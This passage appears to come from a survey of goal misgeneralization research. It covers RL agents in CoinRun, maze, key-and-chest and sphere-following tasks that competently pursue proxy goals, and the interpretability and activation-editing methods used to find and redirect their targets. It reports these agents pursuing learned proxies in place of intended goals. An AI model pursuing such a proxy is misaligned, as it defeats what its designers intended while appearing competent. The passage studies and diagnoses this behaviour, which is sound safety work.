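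Shah and colleagues trained ten agents on the original game and tested each on 1,000 episodes. The agents' average reward was nearly identical whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that the coin had no effect. This seems to conflict with Koch and colleagues' result, but the experiments used different training algorithms and networks, and Shah and colleagues' agents had a memory.

One experiment also measured average reward, which depends on how many coins the agent collects, while the other measured how often the agent reached the end without the coin. Suppose an agent that can't detect the coin collects it in 60 of 100 levels, misses it in 30 and dies or gets stuck in 10. If making the coin visible confuses the agent and it gets stuck in five more levels, it might miss the coin in 25 levels and still collect it in 60. Its miss rate would then be below the baseline, but its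 reward would be the same. It is unknown whether this happened in CoinRun.

Individual runs can reveal more than averages. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' levels, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, although the coin was visible behind it. The agent still had time to go back for the coin and could gain nothing more by moving right.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses CoinRun to illustrate a definition of intention. If an agent travels to the end of the level in order to get the coin, putting the coin in front of it should remove the reason for the trip. An agent trained only on end-of-level coins still goes to the end, so by this definition it didn't intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places no longer makes the trip, so it did intend to get the coin. As with the coin in the room, the tester can see this difference only if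 the game continues after the agent touches the coin.

#### Going through the wall

In the original game, the right-hand end of each level has both a wall and a coin, so an agent that goes there could be seeking the coin, seeking the wall, or just moving right. Moving the coin distinguishes the first possibility from the other two, but an agent that seeks the wall would still behave the same way as one that keeps moving right.

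Koch and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall or simply moving right by making the wall passable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through (95% interval for the rate, 97% to 100%). So the wall had been stopping the agent in ordinary levels, much as the walls of the 5×5 room hold its agent in the corner. The policy moves the agent right and the environment determines where it stops, so removing the wall changes the target revealed by the agent's behaviour without changing the policy.

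The result also fits how training episodes ended. The level stopped as soon as the agent touched the coin, so the agent never had to learn to stay at the wall or turn back.

#### What the critic had learned

The training algorithm, PPO, trains an actor, which is the policy, together with a critic, which estimates the value of each state. PPO makes an action more probable if it turns out better than the critic estimated. After training, the critic doesn't affect what the agent does, but its estimates show which situations it learned to associate with reward.

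Koch and colleagues recorded these estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The high estimates at the end are expected, because an agent near the end in training was about to be rewarded, and even a perfect critic would have learned to value those states highly. The lack of any response to the coin is stronger evidence that the critic learned a proxy, because a level without a coin offers no reward.

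Koch and colleagues also calculated how strongly each pixel affected the estimate. The end wall had at least as much influence as the coin, although the researchers couldn't rule out that the coin had some influence.

The critic had learned to value being at the passable wall, but the actor had learned to move right. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the agent then went through it. If the actor had learned the same proxy as the critic, it would have stopped at the wall or returned to it. Koch and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

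The two proxies could differ because solid walls had kept them from conflicting during training. Inferring an agent's goal from its value function can therefore mislead. Someone who examined only this critic would expect the agent to stay at the wall. Koch and colleagues point out that an actor could misgeneralize even when the critic has learned the true values.

### Keys and chests

Training never separated the coin from the end of the level, so the CoinRun agent had no way to learn which one mattered. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that expecting it to pick the coin may seem unreasonable, but they argue that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard. Realistic environments are also likely to contain many features that coincide with the reward in training but not later.

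The experiment with keys and chests is less ambiguous, because collecting keys, the proxy, never earned a reward. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opening a chest gives a reward.

The number of chests an agent can open is the smaller of the number of keys and the number of chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the limiting factor and each one could earn a reward. Testing reversed this ratio, so half of the keys were useless.

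The agent nevertheless went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the top-right corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying, and spent the rest of the episode there. Koch and colleagues summarize its apparent goal as collecting as many keys as possible and visiting chests now and then. They suggest it learned this proxy partly because it came across keys more often than it received rewards.

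Some of this behaviour barely reduces the agent's reward. With Koch and colleagues' discount factor of 0.999 per step, a 60-step detour for surplus keys reduces the value of the remaining chest by only about 6%. The agent loses much more if it gets stuck in the corner or runs out of time. They also report that the agent earned much less reward in the test mazes than in training, but both the agent's task and the supply of chests differed between the two.

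Abdel Sadek and colleagues made a better comparison, using a similar game with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test mazes. An agent can open at most three chests in either type of maze. They also trained agents entirely on mazes of the test type to find out what a good score there would be. Agents trained in the standard way did well in mazes with few keys but fell short of this score when keys were plentiful, unless about a tenth of their training mazes also had plentiful keys. The agents that fell short still scored highly on the proxy, so they hadn't simply lost the ability to move through the maze.

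### Following the wrong partner

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that received evidence of its mistake while making it. Other researchers had trained the agent to learn by watching others, and Shah and colleagues didn't design the task to produce goal misgeneralization.

The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional landscape with obstacles and five coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in an order that is drawn at random for each episode and unknown to it at the start. It receives a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner controlled by a simple program sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order, then disappeared partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and continue alone.

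In the test, Shah and colleagues gave the agent a new partner that stayed throughout and always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it around the obstacles from one wrong sphere to another, accumulating negative reward. Over 100 runs, the agent scored far worse than a policy that acted at random.

The agent's observations included its past rewards, so in principle it could have detected the problem and started exploring. The *RL²* policies learned to use such information because doing so increased their reward in training. In this agent's training, the partner had always been right, so negative rewards had never been a reason to stop following it. The agent also had an extra training task, predicting the partner's relative position. That task didn't reward following, but it probably made following easier.

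In the closed loop, the target set consists of the states in which the agent is close to its partner. The partner's program determines where this target moves. Replacing the partner therefore sends the agent to different places without changing its policy, much as a joystick command changes a walking robot's direction.

This case meets Shah and colleagues' stricter definition less clearly than CoinRun does. A CoinRun agent that can jump over monsters can surely reach a coin on the way, but finding the order of the spheres without help requires systematic exploration, which is a different skill from following and remembering. The case qualifies if the agent could learn that skill quickly.

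The experiment shows how competence can make a failure worse. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Doing nothing or acting at random usually earns a total reward of 0 or 1 in this task, while competently following the wrong partner earns a large negative one.

Koch and colleagues make the stronger claim that incompetent agents can only cause accidents, while an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can do arbitrarily badly. But accidents can also be very serious, and competence helped the CoinRun agent. Its skill at reaching the end of the level took it past many coins, so it collected more than an agent stuck at the start would have. Competence was harmful in the sphere task because the partner led the agent to spheres that carried a penalty.

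## A maze agent with two targets, and how editing its network redirects it

The CoinRun agent's behaviour revealed a single target, the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and one of these agents has at least two targets. In some new mazes it goes to the cheese, but in others it passes the turning that leads there and heads for the top-right corner, near where the cheese always was in training. Researchers have since found parts of this agent's network that steer it, and edited them to send it elsewhere.

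### Fifteen maze agents

The mazes lie on a 25×25 grid and have no loops, so there is exactly one direct path between any two squares. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze, then moves one square or stays put. Reaching the cheese earns a reward and ends the episode.

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks of the same design, each for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. For the nth network, they put the cheese on a random free square within the top-right n×n squares. In training, the first network always found the cheese in the top-right corner, and it ignores cheese anywhere else. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies the fifth network.

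For that network, the corner was an imperfect proxy even in training, because an agent that walked to the corner square and stopped would have missed the cheese in many mazes. Those mazes distinguished the two goals, in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' sense, yet the network learned to seek the corner as well as the cheese. In the discussion under the researchers' online essay, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, one of them took this as evidence against the idea that training picks out a goal that maximizes the training reward. A commenter doubted that anyone holds that view so strongly.

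### A map of arrows

Watching single runs is a slow way to find the targets, because the policy draws its actions at random. Mini and colleagues instead placed the agent on every free square in turn, recorded the probability of each action and drew an arrow with the components

x = π(right) − π(left), y = π(up) − π(down).

If the policy moves right with probability 0.7, left with 0.1, up with 0.03 and down with 0.07, the arrow points 0.6 to the right and 0.04 down. Following the arrows from any square shows where the agent tends to go. The network has no memory, so one picture describes the whole closed loop for that maze, as the table of 25 actions did for the room. The arrows lose some information, since a missing arrow could mean that the agent stays put or that it is equally likely to go left and right.

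In some mazes, the arrows lead to a dead end on the right-hand side instead of to the cheese or the corner. The researchers at first dismissed these cases as exceptions. They later concluded that the agent's goals are richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the corner", so describing it as having two targets is a simplification.

### Predicting the choice

In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate at one point, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features, and tested it on mazes they had held back:

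| Features used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three distances below | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The agent is less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increases, and the distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. In one maze, the agent made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it did not make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

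The last feature, straight-line distance to the cheese, is surprising. Only the number of steps affects the agent's discounted reward, so cheese behind a wall should be no more attractive when it is close in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence is fairly weak, because the two distances from the decision square are highly correlated and either can nearly replace the other. When they repeated the regression on 13 of the 15 networks, straight-line distance to the cheese had no weight in three and the opposite sign in one. The other two features each had the same sign in all 13.

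The regression on the three features still predicts 17.6% of the outcomes wrongly. Some of these errors must be due to chance, since the policy is random. The regression also only separates runs that reach the cheese from runs that don't, so it doesn't show whether the runs that miss the cheese end in the corner or a dead end.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The network has 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small calculation to every part of the picture. Its internal numbers, called activations, therefore keep roughly the layout of the maze. About halfway through the network, there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids of 16×16 called channels. In channel 55, the activations are positive near the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moves when the cheese does. Mini and colleagues looked through all 128 channels and found 11 that track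 the cheese in this way.

To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers ran the network on a second maze, copied the activations of the 11 channels, and pasted them in while the agent was in the first maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% figure would be close to zero if the channels carried only the position of the cheese.

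A broader comparison gave a less clear result. Here they averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels are sensitive to where the cheese is. But most of their effect remains when the cheese is in the same place, so they seem to carry other information too. The researchers say they had expected a stronger result. They suggest that the channels they picked may have an unusually large influence on the actions, and that averaging over all squares hides large changes at a few important ones.

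### Moving the target with one activation

Mini and colleagues then chose a square in the maze, set the single activation at the corresponding position in channel 55 to 5.5, and held it at that value throughout the run. The agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. In Flint's terms, this comes close to retargeting by a microscopic change, although it doesn't work for every square.

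They measured how well it works with the cheese removed. Suppose the direct path from the start to the chosen square takes t steps, with states s(0), s(1), … and actions a(0), a(1), … . The normalized path probability is

[π(a(0)|s(0)) × … × π(a(t−1)|s(t−1))]^(1/t),

the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves. Taking the mean allows a fair comparison between near and distant squares. Averaged over all squares of 13×13 mazes, it was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

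These probabilities are per step, so the chance of completing a whole path without error is much lower. At 0.647 per step, the agent has a 1.3% chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong move or pause, and at 0.695 it has a 2.6% chance. It can still arrive after a few mistakes, so it succeeds more often than that. When a commenter asked for success rates in the largest mazes, one of the researchers guessed about 50% for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right.

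The agent is least likely to reach squares far from the path to the top-right corner, because it still tends to go to the corner. The edit raises the probability of reaching these squares too, but from a lower starting point. Real cheese also attracts the agent less when it is far from the corner, so an edit that imitates cheese should have the same weakness. Real cheese still attracts the agent more strongly than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also represents the cheese outside the 11 channels.

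### Vectors that weaken or strengthen a pursuit

A second kind of edit changes all 32,768 activations at once. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, both times with the agent at the start, and took the difference:

v_cheese = A(with cheese) − A(without cheese),

where A stands for the activations. They then subtracted v_cheese at every step of the run. At the starting square, this must give exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. At other squares it needn't, because the activations there are different. It worked anyway. In 100 mazes, the subtraction greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the policy somewhat incoherent, so the effect doesn't come from disturbance alone.

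Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, made a similar vector for the top-right corner. He opened a corridor to that corner in a maze and subtracted the network's activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector to the activations draws the agent to the corner, even in some mazes where it would otherwise stop at a dead end. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produces both effects.

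Neither vector works in reverse. Adding the cheese vector doesn't make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector doesn't keep it away from the corner. Turner writes that he doesn't know why. For the cheese, his colleague Peli Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one location. Adding it would then do nothing, since the network already detects the cheese. This also explains why a cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position. In a few mazes, though, the agent behaves differently after the subtraction than when there is no cheese, so this can't be the full explanation.

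Turner repeated the cheese experiment on the other networks. It worked on every network that ever goes out of its way for cheese, although the result for the second network was ambiguous because that network rarely does so.

### Belief or drive

The researchers describe channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. In the discussion under *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a commenter asked why the channel isn't simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is. On that reading, the edit leaves the agent's goal unchanged and gives it a false location for the cheese.

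The researchers gave two replies. The first was that several channels encode the cheese's position but seem to trigger its pursuit under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 42, for example, affects the agent's behaviour only in certain parts of the maze, whereas channel 88 works much like channel 55. Each channel would then feed into a different cheese-seeking computation. The second reply was that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the network draws the agent to a place that normally contains cheese. Any motivation must consist of simpler operations, and one of these may well be detecting where the cheese is.

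The commenter accepted that motivation reduces to simple parts but saw a practical difference between editing an agent's values and editing its beliefs. If the agent makes complicated plans, editing its values might reliably produce a chosen kind of behaviour, but editing its beliefs won't, because it is hard to foresee what the agent will do with a false belief. The researcher who answered agreed, and said this kind of control wasn't his main reason for doing the work.

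The blinding effect of the cheese vector favours the commenter's reading, but experiments with this agent can't settle the question because it was never trained to avoid cheese. A better test would use an agent trained to seek cheese in blue mazes and avoid it in red ones. If a channel encodes only a location, setting an activation in it should attract the agent in a blue maze and repel it in a red one. If the channel encodes a drive to reach that location, the agent should be attracted in both.

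### Plans inside Sokoban and chess networks

Later studies confirm that researchers can find meaningful activations in a policy network and change behaviour by editing them. However, they have mostly found plans for reaching a goal rather than several competing goals.

The most detailed work concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game without being given a model of it. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from the activations at each square whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions form a route from each box to a target. The predictions became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps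 before moving, as one would expect if the network was still computing its plan.

They then wrote a different plan into the network. In levels with a short and a long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the beginning of the long one. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent solved the level by the long route, for edits to the network's final layer:

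| Route changed | Probe vectors | Random vectors of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These edits are more reliable than those in the maze but, unlike them, change only the path to the target set. The boxes still end up on their targets.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan in a similar network can be read without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store future moves, and another 8 mainly mark the positions of targets, boxes and the agent. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a route and erase it. If two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the other. Preventing the 59 channels from carrying information from one step to the next cut the share of levels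 solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. In this network, the location of a target and the plan for reaching it are largely in separate channels. The cheese channels look more like the channels that mark positions, since they mark an object and not a route.

Taufeeque and colleagues also claim that this agent is a mesa-optimizer, AI safety researchers' term for an agent that pursues a learned goal by internal search. They argue that the values in the path channels act as a learned measure of how good each move is, and that this measure differs from the training reward. The reward includes a penalty of 0.1 per step, but the path values don't depend on the route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because its search completes that route first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two. The evidence for search is strong,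 and they found the same main mechanisms in four other trained networks. Whether the path values amount to a goal is more a matter of interpretation.

The earlier study *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) presents such analysis as a way to identify and fix misaligned goals. The Sokoban experiments don't yet test this, because the agent has the intended goal of getting boxes onto targets.

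Chess provides similar evidence. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examines the policy network of the program Leela Chess Zero, which chooses a move without explicit search. Replacing the activations on squares where pieces would land in later moves had an unusually large effect on the move it chose. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and across several lines of play, but these varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override the look-ahead, so a network may not follow a plan found inside it.

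### When a difference vector fails

Researchers are also trying internal edits on more complex controllers. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), a second policy observes the robots and adjusts the activations of a fixed controller at each step. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) applies such edits to models that navigate using images and verbal instructions.

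But the simple method from the maze can fail even on an easy task. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, trained a small network to reach a goal by either of two routes and then tried to make it prefer one. They took the average activations from runs along each route and added the difference:

| Method | Takes upper route when steered up | Takes lower route when steered down |
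|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43% | 57% |
| Difference between average activations | 41% | 52% |
| Gradient method | 82% | 83% |
| Further training | 86% | 92% |

The difference vector fails because the agent chooses its route at a square where the network receives the same observation whichever way the agent then goes. The network's activations there are identical, so their difference is zero. The activations differ only later, on the two routes, after the agent has chosen.

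The gradient method calculates how a change in the activations h would alter the probability of each action the agent took, and weights it by the outcome:

v = average of (G − b) ∇_h log π(a|o),

where o is the observation, a the action, G the return that followed under the new preference, and b a baseline for that observation. Actions can have different gradients even when the activations are the same, so this vector can separate the two routes.

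The failure doesn't contradict the maze results. Mini and colleagues compared a picture with cheese to one without, so the network had a visible difference to encode, whereas Poupart and colleagues compared two choices in an unchanged maze. A difference vector thus seems to need an input feature that corresponds to the behaviour, and there may be no such feature for a preference between two equally visible routes.

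## How training levels and their order determine the target

Which target an agent learns depends largely on its training levels. Two policies that take the same actions on every training level receive the same rewards, so training can't select between them based on reward, even if they would behave completely differently elsewhere, as coin-seeking and corner-seeking policies can in the 5×5 room.

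Shah and colleagues explain that the outcome then depends on chance, such as the network's random initial weights, and on the learner's inductive biases, which are the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to learn some functions more easily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier because it depends on simpler features, as moving right does compared with recognizing a coin, or because it gives more frequent feedback, as collecting keys does compared with opening chests.

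Variety in training levels helps an agent learn the intended goal only if it separates that goal from the proxy. The CoinRun agent learned to handle new obstacles by training on thousands of different levels, but the coin was at the right-hand end of all of them.

### Varying where the reward is

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some of their levels. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to run past it in testing, and larger percentages reduced this behaviour further.

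The incentive to learn about the coin was tiny, but even an incentive this small can apparently change the target. An agent trained only on end-of-level coins, like the one Armstrong and colleagues tested, fails to get a randomly placed coin in about 41% of levels. If levels with randomly placed coins make up 2% of training, the agent loses at most 0.8% of its reward by missing those coins.

Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins at random positions in only the rightmost 20% of each level, and it then went for coins anywhere in the level. The evidence consists of recordings, including the randomly selected runs in *coinrun videos*, and doesn't include success rates.

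The habit of going to the corner of a maze is more persistent. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region that contained the cheese from one square to 16×16, their agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but location still influenced them until the region was quite large. The layout may explain the difference. An agent that moves right until it is near a coin will pass most coins wherever they are. In a maze, an agent that heads for the corner until it is near the cheese can still fail, because its path may never come near the cheese.

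### Colour or shape

The cheese is an object, while the corner is a place. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem), so colour seemed to matter more than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this comparison. The agent often could not see the red line, because the program shrinks each image from 512×512 to 64×64 pixels before the agent receives it. In a sample of the largest mazes, this erased the line about half the time but the gem only 20% of the time.

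They built a simpler version, with 5×5 mazes, no dead ends and objects that stayed visible. This cut training from 40 hours to 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so they could train over 1,000 agents. They usually trained 100 at a time, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the training mazes. Most of the agents trained on yellow lines still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem.

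Their explanation is that the agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one and earn the same reward in training. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect a green line but not a red one, and the reverse is true for an agent that relies on the red channel.

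To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures and compared each agent's choices. Agents that preferred green lines to red ones also tended to prefer the yellow gem to a red line, a relationship that accounted for 56% of the variation between agents. Agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one colour channel against a black background, also split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers don't know why.

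Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one training run in 512 produces such an agent, a batch of 100 runs has an 82% chance of producing none.

Brown and Young found the opposite tendency, with shape usually mattering more than colour. The set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
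|---|---|---|---|
| Training goal | Yellow line | Yellow, red or white line | One or two of 12 coloured shapes |
| Visibility of objects | 1–4 coloured pixels in the largest mazes, or none | Shapes visible | Each object drawn in a 16×16-pixel square |
| Main influence on choice | Colour | Colour channel, varying with the seed | Usually shape |

An agent can't learn much about shape from a few pixels. Yellow also shares one colour channel with red and another with green, whereas Brown and Young's red, blue and green use one channel each. Brown and Young also used black goals, which were the same colour as the maze walls, so colour was a poor guide for those agents. The networks differed too, and nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

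Even in Brown and Young's mazes, agents didn't always prefer shape to colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

### Training on one goal and then another

Brown and Young were mainly interested in training with more than one stage. Each goal was an object with one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They trained one agent on each of these 12 objects for 3 million steps in randomly generated 8×8 mazes. They then copied each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in total.

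The scores mentioned earlier predicted choices in held-out pairs of objects with 89.73% accuracy. This average includes additional agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, and excludes near-ties, in which an agent preferred one object by less than 10 percentage points.

Averaging the scores of all objects that share a colour or shape shows how much an agent favours that feature. Three patterns stand out:

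- **Early preferences persist.** An agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses.
- **Repeated features get stronger.** When an agent trained on red diamonds went on to train on red crosses, its preference for red increased.
- **Existing preferences block new ones.** That same agent acquired a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses.

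The way reward works helps explain all three. The second stage contained no blue diamonds, so a tendency to pursue them never reduced the agent's reward. An agent that already goes to red objects will reach a red cross without knowing anything about crosses, so it has little left to learn. Some agents' reward didn't drop when the goal changed to an object with a feature they already favoured.

The order of the training stages matters when the goals share a feature. Agents were often much less attracted to crosses if the cross came second. When the goals shared no feature, reversing the order had no strong effect.

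### A model of how preferences form

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten numbers and simulates how training would change w.

Each object has a feature vector φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. The model gives the object the value

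v = φ · Sw,

where S is a matrix that controls how easily agents learn each feature and how far training on one feature affects another. If the object is alone in a maze, the predicted probability of reaching it is p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). For each training stage, the simulation adjusts w by gradient ascent to increase

p + τh(p),

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy, which is largest when p is one half. The entropy term prevents p from reaching 1. Setting the gradient to zero shows that training stops when v = 1/τ. With the fitted τ of 0.698, that corresponds to p = 81%.

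The simplest case, in which S has no effect and all values start at zero, already reproduces the observed patterns. Write V for the final value 1/τ. Training on a red cross raises the values of "red" and "cross" equally until they add up to V, so each ends at V/2. If the agent first trains on red diamonds, "red" is already at V/2 when it starts on red crosses. Only V/2 is missing, and the two features of the red cross share it:

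| Training | Value of "red" | Value of "cross" | Value of "diamond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | V/2 | V/2 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3V/4 | V/4 | V/2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3V/4 | V/2 | V/4 |

The diamond keeps its value, red gains value, and the cross gets half the value it would otherwise have had. Psychologists have long used a similar model, by Rescorla and Wagner, to explain why an animal that already associates a light with food learns little about a sound added later.

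In the fitted S, about two thirds of the gain from training on a red cross goes to "cross", and slightly more than half of the gain from training on a red diamond goes to "red". These splits agree with the preferences of the agents trained on those objects.

To fit S, τ and the starting value of w, 57 numbers in all, Brown and Young used 298 agents, including those trained with unrewarded objects. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed and predicted choices, which is zero for a perfect prediction:

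| Model | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Treats both stages as simultaneous | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Ignores the first stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Fitting feature values separately to each agent's actual choices would give an error of 0.125, the lowest that any model of this kind could reach. The full model's error is 89% of the way from that of uniform guessing to this minimum. The model did almost as well in cross-validation, with an error of 0.153 on agents left out of the fitting.

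The right-hand column is the fairer test of whether history matters. The first three models are equivalent for agents with only one training stage, so they differ only in how they treat the sequence of stages. Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse. Ignoring the order worsens them much less, so order effects seem to be real but account for little of the overall variation.

The model has been fitted to only one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single random seed. Given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, this makes conclusions about individual agents, such as the one trained on blue diamonds and red crosses, less reliable than the averages over many agents.

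### Choosing levels by regret

A designer who knows that an agent might learn to seek the corner can simply move the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues look for a method that works without knowing the proxy in advance. They use regret, the difference between the best possible expected return on a level and what the policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ),

where R is the true goal, π the policy and θ the level. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but a lot when the cheese is elsewhere. Searching for levels with high regret should therefore find the levels that expose the proxy.

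Ordinary training can accept a policy that pursues a proxy instead of the true goal, according to the paper's first theorem. A level is "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return for the true goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of training levels are distinguishing, and on the rest every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A policy that always pursues the proxy optimally then has an average return at most α below the best. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, it can accept this one. If a share β of the levels in later use are distinguishing, the policy's average return there can be more than βC below the best.

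This shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, not that it will happen. The theorem leaves out inductive biases, which could favour the true goal.

The second theorem concerns minimax expected regret, an objective that selects the policy whose largest expected regret on any level is as small as possible. Because the policy observes the whole level, a single policy could in principle act optimally on every level, which would make its maximum regret zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has an expected regret of at most ε on every level, so its average regret is also at most ε for any mixture of levels.

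The guarantee assumes that training can use distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct on them. It also assumes that a program called the adversary finds the level distribution with the highest regret, although a slightly imperfect adversary weakens the bound only in proportion to its error. If the policy can't observe everything, the bound must allow for the regret that no policy could avoid. The theorem covers only levels in the chosen set, so it doesn't apply to kinds of level that the generator can't produce.

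Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze. The cheese was usually in the top-left corner in one and on a dish in another, and the third was the game with keys and chests. They compared three ways of choosing levels:

- **Domain randomization** draws training levels from a fixed distribution.
- **Robust prioritized level replay** estimates the regret of randomly drawn levels, stores the ones with the highest regret and trains the agent on those.
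- **ACCEL** does the same but also makes random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions that have high regret.

Agents trained with domain randomization needed about 10% of their levels to be distinguishing before they learned the true goal in the corner maze and the game with keys, and about 1% in the maze with the dish. Replay and ACCEL almost always made distinguishing levels more common in training than in the original distribution. In the corner maze, agents trained with either method learned the true goal when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing.

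The results depended on how well the adversary could estimate regret. When a separate program calculated the best possible return exactly, ACCEL worked in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. This calculation is feasible for a small maze but rarely for a realistic task. The practical alternative is to use the highest return the agent has achieved on a level as the estimate of the best possible return.

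That estimate failed in the game with keys. Its distinguishing levels contain few chests, so the agent seldom gets a high return there by chance. The estimated best return is then too low, so the estimated regret is small and the adversary does not select the levels the agent most needs to train on. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization.

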